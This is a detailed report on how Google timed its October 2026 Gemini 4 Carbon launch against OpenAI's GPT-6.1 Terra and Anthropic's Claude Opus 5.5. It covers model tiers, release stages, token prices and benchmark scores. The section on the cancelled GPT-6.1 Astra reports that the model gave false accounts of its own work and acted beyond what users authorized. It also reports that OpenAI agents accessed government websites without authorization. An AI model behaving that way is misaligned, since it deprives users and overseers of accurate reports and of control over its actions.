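# The timing of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon launch in October 2026 against OpenAI and Anthropic

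## The three companies, their models and how a launch is measured

Gemini 4 Carbon is an AI model that Google announced on October 28, 2026. Like its rivals, it is a large language model that reads and writes text and computer code and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. On October 26, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of its predecessor (*Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*). On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, published a new version of its ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. Carbon took first place by one point the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), though only selected users could try it. Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares to the public.

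The dates are so close that one might suspect the companies timed their launches against one another. Testing this requires care, because "launch" can mean several different events and the ranking itself changed the day before Carbon appeared on it.

### Model tiers in October 2026

Each company sells several models that differ in ability and price. The most capable is usually called the flagship, and a mid-tier model is a cheaper one for routine work, though neither term has a fixed definition.

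OpenAI had four tiers: Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Over the summer it had only the last three, and TechSpot described Sol as the company's flagship. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) described Terra as OpenAI's "balanced model for everyday work" and Luna as its fastest and most affordable. In September OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra above Sol, and reporters' labels for the middle of the range became less consistent. Axios, in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), had called Terra "mid-range" in July, and Quartz (2026) had called it "mid-tier". By late September Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, was describing Sol as "mid-priced". Both models fit these labels, since they lie between Astra, the flagship, and Luna, the cheapest, with Terra at half Sol's price.

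OpenAI updates its tiers separately, so a higher version number does not necessarily mean a higher-scoring model. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, is cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and scores lower.

Anthropic's models are all called Claude, and the tiers are Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Of the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis compared in October, Claude Fable 5.1 cost the most to run, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, so either could be called the flagship, depending on the measure. Because of its higher score, Opus 5.5 is the model that matters most in comparisons with Carbon. *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026) dates it to September 22. Sonnet is the mid-tier line, and Haiku is the small model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at the same token prices as Claude Sonnet 5.

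Google was between two generations of models. Its Flash models are the cheaper line, and it replaces them quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came out three weeks after the company's previous language model. By October 8, Google was automatically sending requests for the older 3.7 Flash to its replacement.

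Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon to the general public on October 13 as its most capable model. Fifteen days later, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), called Carbon "our strongest model" in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) described Argon as the previous flagship. But Argon remained the best Gemini model that an ordinary business could buy, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a directory for software buyers, advised readers to plan on Argon and treat Carbon as a later upgrade. Two more models followed in November. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* associates Carbon with advanced reasoning, Hydrogen with fast coding and Neon with flexible performance.

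### Announcement, restricted release and general release

A model's launch can mean its announcement, its restricted release or its general release. The company usually announces the model with a blog post and test results. It may also open the model to chosen users, such as security teams, in a restricted release. In a general release, any paying developer or subscriber can use the model. Developers use it through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model.

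A chronology could defensibly date the launch of GPT-6 Astra to September 3, September 4 or some day in the week after. Schoon (2026) reported the launch on September 3 in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*, but the headline added that readers could not use the model yet. On the same day, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, treated the launch as the start of a gradual release, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, expected Astra to reach paying ChatGPT users and the API over the coming week. On September 4, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, it was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans at $100 and $200 a month.

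Google announced Carbon and released it to a restricted group at the same time. The first to get access were members of its Fairwind Program, which had opened on September 2 alongside a security version of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services get early access because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google limits use to employees on internal security teams and requires protections such as multi-factor authentication. Google counts more than 650 partners, but only some of them received Carbon at first. According to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026), the US government was also testing the model while Google worked on its safeguards.

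Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) reported the release the same day. The choice of launch date matters considerably, because Google announced Carbon two days after OpenAI released Terra, but ordinary customers waited fifteen days.

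The companies' own labels are not a reliable guide to how widely a model is available. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* apply "GA", for "generally available", to a cybersecurity version of Argon that only approved Fairwind members can use. OpenAI marked Terra as GA on October 26 in its *Versjonsmerknader*, the Norwegian edition of its release notes, while the model was still reaching accounts in stages. Terra worked in the API, in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Google also uses the label "preview" for early access to a feature, as Google Cloud did in November for Gemini 4 Hydrogen inside CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code.

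### Token prices, effort settings and cost per task

Developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Companies quote one price per million tokens of input, which the developer sends to the model, and a higher price per million tokens of output, which the model produces, including its reasoning. A price of $2/$10 means $2 for input and $10 for output. They often charge a much lower rate for cached input, which the model has already processed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026), for example, lists cached input at five cents.

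A quoted price may also be temporary. Google sold both Argon and Carbon at half their standard rate, an introductory price with no confirmed end date. OpenAI told Franzen that its September prices for GPT-6 Sol and Luna were permanent. Artificial Analysis uses Google's standard rates in its charts, so its cost figures for Carbon are about twice what the first customers would have paid.

The price of a token says little about the price of a finished job, because models differ in how many tokens they use. The basic calculation is:

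cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose two hypothetical models each read 200,000 tokens to complete the same task. Model A charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. It reasons at length and produces 300,000 output tokens, so the task costs $0.20 for input and $1.50 for output, or $1.70 in total. Model B charges $2 and $10 but produces only 100,000 output tokens, so the task costs $0.40 plus $1.00, or $1.40. Model A costs about 21% more for the task even though its price per token is half of Model B's.

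Real bills are more complicated because a model working as an agent takes many steps and may have to reread the task's history at each one. Franzen therefore stresses how many calls a workflow makes and how much material it replays. Artificial Analysis takes its token counts from each model's API provider where it can, and adjusts the cost for how often the model typically uses cached input.

The effort setting also controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, on a scale such as low, high and max. More effort generally raises both the score and the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's ranking at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at max, for $10.04. The same model can therefore be called cheap or leading depending on its setting. The labels do not match across companies, and the headline comparison in October set Carbon at high against Opus 5.5 at max.

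### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes rankings, prices and costs for models from many companies. Its best-known product is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests that runs from 0 to 100. The October version combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis considers it the most useful single measure for comparing language models, but acknowledges that it may not apply directly to every use. The tests are mainly in English and mainly text, and the score doesn't cover speech or other languages.

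AI models do some of the marking, including models from the companies being compared. For its main test of knowledge work, the firm draws judges from panels with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This mix is a sensible precaution against models favoring work from their own family, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't.

A gap of one point on this scale is small. One of the science tests has 70 tasks and counts for 15% of the total, so a model that solved five more of those tasks would gain about one point overall (5 ÷ 70 × 15 ≈ 1.07). The headline scores are also whole numbers, so models scoring 59 and 58 could be almost level or nearly two points apart.

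Journalists and software buyers use the ranking anyway. Franzen put Carbon's first place in the headline at VentureBeat, a technology news site. TrustList cited the independent figure of 59 alongside Google's reported results for its own model, which TrustList declined to store as scores. But coverage does not always agree. On November 10, thirteen days after Artificial Analysis placed Carbon above Opus 5.5, Blake still listed Opus 5.5 as leading the Index with 58. Blake may have used an older list, or one that left out models without public access.

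The tests in the Index also change. When the leading models all do very well on a test, it no longer separates them, and the firm calls it saturated. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test for that reason and added a test with private questions, which are harder for a company to train its model on in advance. The firm had held back updates during a run of major launches to keep the Index stable, but decided that the field was moving too fast to wait.

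Every such revision changes the scores, even for models that have not changed. Removing an easy test lowers the average of any model that did well on it, and changing the tests' weights also shifts scores. When version 5 replaced version 4.3 on October 27, the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and max effort grew from 20 points to 29. The difference between a version 4 score and a version 5 score therefore does not measure progress.

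### Selected launches, September to November 2026

| Date | Company | Model | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | General release |
| September 2 | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Restricted release |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Announcement; phased release begins |
| September 4 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Phased release reaches Business and Pro subscribers |
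| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | General release |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | General release |
| October 13 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | General release |
| October 26 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra | General release, in stages |
| October 28 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Announcement and restricted release |
| November 10 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | General release |
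| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | General release |
| November 19 | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Preview in CodeMender |

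## September to mid-October 2026: rival launches and Google's return with Gemini 4 Argon

At the start of September 2026, Google's most recent model above the Flash line was still Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By the end of the month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company had gone more than seven months without a new proprietary model in that class. It kept releasing Flash models during that time. OpenAI and Anthropic released six models between them in September alone.

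### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the change of leadership at DeepMind

Gemini 3.5 Pro was meant to fill the gap. When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, it wrote that its staff were already using 3.5 Pro and that it hoped to release the model the next month, as PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) recounts. At Google's developer conference in May, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also gave June as the date, but Google did not release the model that month.

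On July 16, Bloomberg News reported that the main problem was coding. Dunya News' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), which carries the Reuters version of the story, attributes the report to ten current and former employees. In late June, Google had updated Gemini's training data to try to improve its coding, but the results fell short of expectations. PYMNTS adds two organizational causes from the same Bloomberg story: many layers of people helped prepare a model for release, and competing groups inside Google were each building their own AI coding tools.

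Google did not give its own reason for the delay. Its spokesperson said it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, was "productively engaged" with the US government on model testing, and was releasing other models quickly. Both articles call the model "months behind schedule", which is loose because in mid-July it was only sixteen days past the June deadline, although many people had expected it at the May conference. The delay did not reach months until later in the summer.

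Google's rivals had also lost time, but because of the US government. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 the week before, after government requests over national security delayed it. Anthropic had switched off its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users after a US export control order of June 12. The government lifted the restrictions late that month, once Anthropic had added safeguards. Despite these delays, both rivals had models that outperformed Gemini, which worried some of the engineers and managers at Google.

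On August 5, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the chief executive's title, and later signed Google's announcements of both Argon and Carbon.

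Hassabis stayed with the group, but several other senior people left. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined the company, and Alphabet invested in it. Google had already lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% on the July report of the delay and about 5% on the August 5 news.

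The August reshuffle cannot have caused the delay, because it came five weeks after the end of June. The earlier departures might have contributed, but Nolan lists them among Google's difficulties without linking them to the missed date.

Hassabis's farewell note to staff had named an unreleased model, Gemini 4. Six days later the analysis firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to cover its absence. IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news item about the SemiAnalysis report, adds that 3.5 Pro had appeared in July on Arena, a site where people compare models. One user said they had time for only one test before it disappeared after 30 minutes.

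SemiAnalysis also put Google eighth among AI labs on the Intelligence Index. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and the best models from Chinese open-weight labs were all ahead of Gemini. The prediction about 3.5 Pro was at least partly right, because Google had not released the model when it announced Argon seven weeks later.

### The September launches

OpenAI began its phased release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a day after Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came out. Astra scored 53 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and took first place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, reportedly about 90 minutes later.

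Anthropic released its next model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, around September 28. Artificial Analysis gives the mid-tier model 64% on Terminal Bench 4, which tests models on tasks carried out through a computer's command line. That is higher than the scores for Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 (60%) and GPT-6 Astra (59%).

The following day OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, then seven days old, with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it announced at DevDay, its annual developer conference in San Francisco. The new model scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below GPT-6 Astra, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. OpenAI's own results were similar. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* that the model equalled Astra's score on DeepSWE 1.1, a software engineering test, with roughly a fifth as many tokens per task. On AutomationBench, which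 tests multistep business workflows, it fell just short of Astra but beat Opus 5.5.

Wheatley found the naming confusing, since a model from the middle of OpenAI's range now performed almost as well as the flagship, Astra. The lower price of the mid-range model made Astra less attractive, and OpenAI had just decided not to update Astra.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

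Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. The first was deception, as the model sometimes gave users untruthful accounts of what it had and had not done. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

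The two faults make each other worse. A user can often correct an unauthorized action if the model reports it accurately, but a false report hides the need to do so. Both faults matter more in a model that people leave to work alone for long periods, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better. Jain made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

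News organizations disagreed over whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying it, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had chosen not to release it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, followed the Journal in treating it as cancelled. The Journal gave more detail, reporting that OpenAI would instead turn to improving the safety of future models, which the company expected to be even more capable. "Cancelled" is therefore the better word for this version of the model, though OpenAI had not given up on the Astra line.

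The stated reasons are OpenAI's own, and neither the Journal nor the Associated Press cites an outside test of the model. They are still believable, because withholding a stronger model had an obvious commercial cost and OpenAI was already in difficulty over the same kind of behavior. The week before, it had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

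Political pressure was also rising, and OpenAI had reasons to be seen acting cautiously. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington on September 29, the day after the announcement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. But the company kept releasing models, launching GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same week as the training pause and GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation became public.

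The cancellation left OpenAI without a new flagship in October. GPT-6 Astra remained its strongest public model that month, and its main release was the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. If OpenAI had kept to its plan, Google would probably have faced a stronger rival when it launched Carbon.

### Argon's restricted release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two days after the Journal's report and one day after GPT-6.1 Sol. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described the model as being for coding, office work and cyber defense, and said it was "rolling out soon".

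Argon's first users were members of the Fairwind Program, which Google DeepMind runs with Google Cloud, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026). The program had opened with a security model, but Argon was a general-purpose model, meant also for long software, legal and financial tasks. The program therefore now served as the first stage of an ordinary product launch as well as a channel for security tools.

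Paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan, were due to get access next. Google had not confirmed a date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). As of September 30, ordinary businesses could not yet use Argon or plan when to adopt it.

Doubts about Argon appeared within a day. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that the model did less well in real use than its test scores suggested. Google defended the model's performance. Few people outside the company had access at that point, so most readers could not check either claim.

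### Argon's scores at launch

Artificial Analysis did have access, and it published its results on the day of the announcement. At high effort, its highest available setting, Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In its headline, the firm declared Google "back as one of the top three labs". That is fair as a ranking of companies, and a large rise from eighth place in August. But Argon was still five points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

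| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (version 4) | 53 | 53 | 52 | 30 |
| Terminal Bench 4 | 57% | 59% | – | 4% |
| Knowledge test: accuracy | 50% | 63% | – | 55% |
| Knowledge test: hallucination rate | 15% | 51% | 54% | – |
| Average output tokens per task | 62,000 | 27,000 | – | – |

Most of the improvement came in agentic, or multistep, work, where Gemini models had been weak. On Terminal Bench 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 4% and Argon scored 57%, close behind Astra and the two Claude models. On AutomationBench-AA, the firm's version of the business workflow test, Argon came first with 78%, seven points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

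Argon's results on AA-Briefcase, another agentic test, were more uneven. It met 65% of the requirements on the test's marking scheme, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded, but did less well on the quality of its analysis and especially on presentation. Its output could therefore contain what the task required but still need work before going to a client. This may be part of what Schoon's critics had noticed, but that is only a guess.

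Argon's hallucination rate, 15%, was the lowest of any model that scored 45 or more on the Index. The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model guesses wrongly instead of declining, so a lower rate doesn't mean that Argon knew more. Out of 100 questions, Argon would answer 50 correctly, guess wrongly on about 7 or 8, and decline about 42. GPT-6 Astra would answer 63 correctly, guess wrongly on about 19, and decline about 18.

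Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. Argon's tendency to decline to answer is useful to a lawyer checking a precedent, while someone brainstorming might prefer Astra. The firm's overall scores for the test are almost level, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so its gain on this test came from declining questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

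Argon used more than twice as many output tokens per task as Astra. Google had added a feature to its API, Long Decode Continuation, that pauses a very long response and resumes it in a follow-up request, so the model can produce up to a million tokens without the connection timing out. With the introductory discount, Argon still cost less than Astra, at $1.99 per task against $3.26, but at the standard price it would cost $3.98. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower on the Index, cost about $0.74 per task.

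### The general release and the two-week interval

The competition was wider than these three companies. On October 12, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, the day before Google made Argon generally available.

Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13. Reuters described the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and the leadership change at DeepMind. The Reuters text quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the day as Wednesday, but Google's post and Slashdot's entry are both dated October 13, which was a Tuesday.

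Google said in the October post that Argon outperformed other frontier models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news-checking site, found that the post named the rival models only in images. One image was a table with 19 rows of test results, in which Argon led outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five. Google produced Argon's figure itself in ten of the 19 rows. This is normal for a launch, but the count of 13 wins depends on Google's choice of tests and partly on its own testing.

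Google's claim to lead the Vals Index had firmer support because an outside company, Vals AI, runs that ranking. Like the Intelligence Index, it combines several tests into one score. The Stochastic Parrot confirmed that Argon was first by 1.9 points, although Google's chart did not include the second-place model. In mid-October, Argon led one independent ranking and was five points behind Opus 5.5 on another. The two rankings use different tests and weights, so both results can be correct.

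Accounts of Carbon's launch often place it "two weeks after Argon". This is about right if the count starts from Argon's general release, but it compares one model's arrival with ordinary customers to the other's announcement. Comparing like with like doubles the interval:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Argon's general release, October 13 | Carbon's announcement, October 28 | 15 |
| Argon's announcement, September 30 | Carbon's announcement, October 28 | 28 |
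| Argon's general release, October 13 | Carbon's general release, November 10 | 28 |

Each model spent 13 days in restricted release, and Carbon followed Argon by exactly four weeks at both stages.

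## October 26: OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra at half its predecessor's price

OpenAI's main release of October, GPT-6.1 Terra, came two days before Google announced Carbon. It cost $1/$5, compared with $2/$12 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Developers had to switch models to get the lower rate because OpenAI did not cut the price of an existing model that day.

### The size of the reduction

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Terra's standard prices were 50% lower than those of both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. That figure is exact for Sol but understates the reduction from GPT-5.6 Terra, which EconoTimes noted varies by token type.

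| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra | Reduction from GPT-5.6 Terra | Reduction from GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Output | $12.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | 58% | 50% |
| Cached input | about $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.05 | about 75% | 50% |

The cached input price of $0.20 for GPT-5.6 Terra is an estimate. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a 90% discount on cached input for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimate assumes the same discount on GPT-5.6 Terra's $2 input price.

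OpenAI had already cut GPT-5.6 Terra's price by 20% on July 30, from a launch price that the AI site Tabbit lists as $2.50/$15. Compared with that launch price, GPT-6.1 Terra is 60% cheaper for input and 67% cheaper for output.

Very long requests lose much of the saving. Aleinikov (2026) points out in *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol* that OpenAI doubles the input and cached rates and charges 1.5 times as much for output once a request passes 272,000 input tokens. The surcharge covers the whole request, so Terra then costs $2 for input and $7.50 for output. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10 but keeps those rates up to a million tokens. With 400,000 tokens of context, an agent's turn costs almost the same on either model.

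OpenAI let subscribers run more tasks within their plans' usage allowance with the new Terra than with the old one, but did not lower their monthly fee.

### What Terra could do

OpenAI designed Terra for office work that involves operating a computer, such as copying invoice details into accounting software, filling out forms and editing videos. It tested the model on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks such as turning architectural drawings into a 3D model. At medium effort, Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra at about a third of the cost. OpenAI also said it performed on par with GPT-6 Astra, which costs ten times as much per token.

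The new prices alone could explain why Terra cost a third as much as its predecessor. If both models had used the same number of tokens of each type, the bill would have fallen to between 25% and 50% of the old one, depending on how much of the input was cached. The lower cost therefore does not show that Terra needed fewer tokens.

The gains in coding and factual accuracy were larger. On Terminal Bench 4, Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks at max effort, against 21.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, as 최 (2026), in *오픈AI, API 가격 50% 낮춘 'GPT-6.1 테라' 공개*, reported for a Korean news site. OpenAI also ran an internal test with questions meant to provoke factual errors:

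| Effort setting | GPT-5.6 Terra, error rate | GPT-6.1 Terra, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Max | about 22% | 4.3% |

Terra made fewer errors at low effort than its predecessor did at max. Customers who want reliable answers may value that more than the price cut, because low effort is also much cheaper. But OpenAI chose questions that its models tend to get wrong, so the results don't predict how often Terra errs in ordinary use.

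최 also reports that Terra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for judging dangerous capabilities. OpenAI nevertheless immediately began a staged rollout to paying users. Google limited Carbon to selected users for its first 13 days.

OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra over Terra for the most complex coding. Independent results partly support that advice. Aleinikov cites Artificial Analysis scores of 48 for Terra, 52 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 56 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, all at max effort on version 4 of the Intelligence Index. But on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test from the AI company Cognition, Artificial Analysis found that Terra and Astra both scored 42%. The test has 132 tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task only if the project's maintainer would accept its change. On that kind of work, a developer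 could use Terra at a tenth of Astra's token price without an obvious loss of quality.

Scores that companies publish for their own models are harder to compare. Anthropic reported 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5 on Terminal Bench 4, while Artificial Analysis gives the same model 64%. Part of Sonnet 5.5's 20-point lead over Terra in the companies' own figures may therefore come from how each company ran the test. LeMagIT's *OpenAI casse les prix de GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) cites analysts who complained that the benchmarks do not resemble the way businesses use these models and who found the number of models on offer confusing.

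### Price changes from July to October

Terra's price followed three months of reductions and temporary discounts.

| Date | Company | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra cut by 20% | $2/$12 |
| August 21 | OpenAI | Temporary cut to GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra announced | $10/$50 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol released, with GPT-6 Luna | $2/$10 for Sol |
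| September 29 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol released, with cheaper cached input | $2/$10 |
| September 30 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon announced at an introductory price | $2/$10, then $4/$20 |
| October 7 | Anthropic | Cached input for Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut to $0.10 | $2/$10 |
| October 26 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra released | $1/$5 |
| October 28 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon announced at an introductory price | $2/$10, then $4/$20 |

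GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol after the August cut. By replacing the model, OpenAI had turned a temporary discount into a larger, permanent one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the cost per task on version 4 of the Index fell from $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The second step is more surprising, because GPT-6.1 Sol had the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol and used roughly 10% to 30% more output tokens, yet a task cost 31% less. OpenAI had changed only the price of cached input, which it cut from $0.20 to $0.10. Rereading earlier material must therefore make up a large part of an agent's bill, unless the newer model also read much less. A buyer who compared only input and output prices would have missed the reduction.

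Google instead offered a temporary discount on Argon and Carbon. Google Cloud eventually set an end date, listing both models at $2/$10 through November 30 and $4/$20 from December 1. Customers received the discount as credits for half of their net spending, and it excluded the special cybersecurity versions.

That list dates from the last day of the discount, so it gives the prices Google planned to charge in December. If Google kept to that schedule, the discount ended on time and Carbon has cost $4/$20 since, with cached input at $0.20. Ordinary customers had Argon at half price for seven weeks but Carbon for only three, because they could not use Carbon until November 10.

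### Cost per task on version 5 of the Index

The day after Terra's release, Artificial Analysis published costs for the new version of its Index.

| Model and effort | Token price | Cost per task | Multiple of Terra's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | $1/$5 | $0.96 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | $2/$10 | $1.27 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), introductory price | $2/$10 | $3.88 | 4.0 |
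| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $10/$50 | about $6.25 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), standard price | $4/$20 | $7.68 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), standard price | $4/$20 | $7.76 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about $4/$20 | $10.04 | 10.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | $10/$50 | $13.04 | 13.6 |

Opus 5.5's token price in the table follows from OpenAI's statement that Terra costs a quarter as much per token.

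Terra was the cheapest of the ten highest-scoring models that the firm compared, but its cost per task was more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's. All three of Terra's rates are half of Sol's, so a task would have cost about $0.64 if both models had used the same number of tokens. Terra used more, which brought the cost to $0.96, 24% less than Sol's. On the previous version of the Index, which had a different mix of tests, Terra cost 44% less than Sol, at $0.40 per task against $0.72.

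Aleinikov explains the 44% by the number of output tokens. Terra produced 130 million of them on the earlier version of the Index, and Sol produced 67 million. This is right in direction, but the numbers imply a much bigger effect than Aleinikov describes:

Terra's output: 130 million × $5 per million = $650

Sol's output: 67 million × $10 per million = $670

Terra produced so many more output tokens that, despite its lower price, its output cost only 3% less than its predecessor's. If the token counts and the costs come from the same runs, most of the saving must have come from input. Terra's input tokens cost half as much each, and there were probably fewer of them.

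Carbon and Opus 5.5 are easier to compare because their standard token prices are about the same. Artificial Analysis found that Carbon used 123,000 output tokens per task and Opus 5.5 used 173,000. At $20 per million tokens, that output cost $2.46 for Carbon and $3.46 for Opus 5.5, which accounts for $1.00 of the $2.28 difference in cost per task. The remaining $1.28 must come from input and caching charges.

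Google's introductory price then cut Carbon's cost by a further $3.88 per task, making it $6.16 cheaper than Opus 5.5. When the discount ended, the gap returned to $2.28.

### The case for a price war

In a price war, companies respond to each other's price cuts and give up profit to keep customers. Prices can also fall because models become cheaper to run. Both can happen at once, since lower costs allow a company to charge less and competition gives it a reason to.

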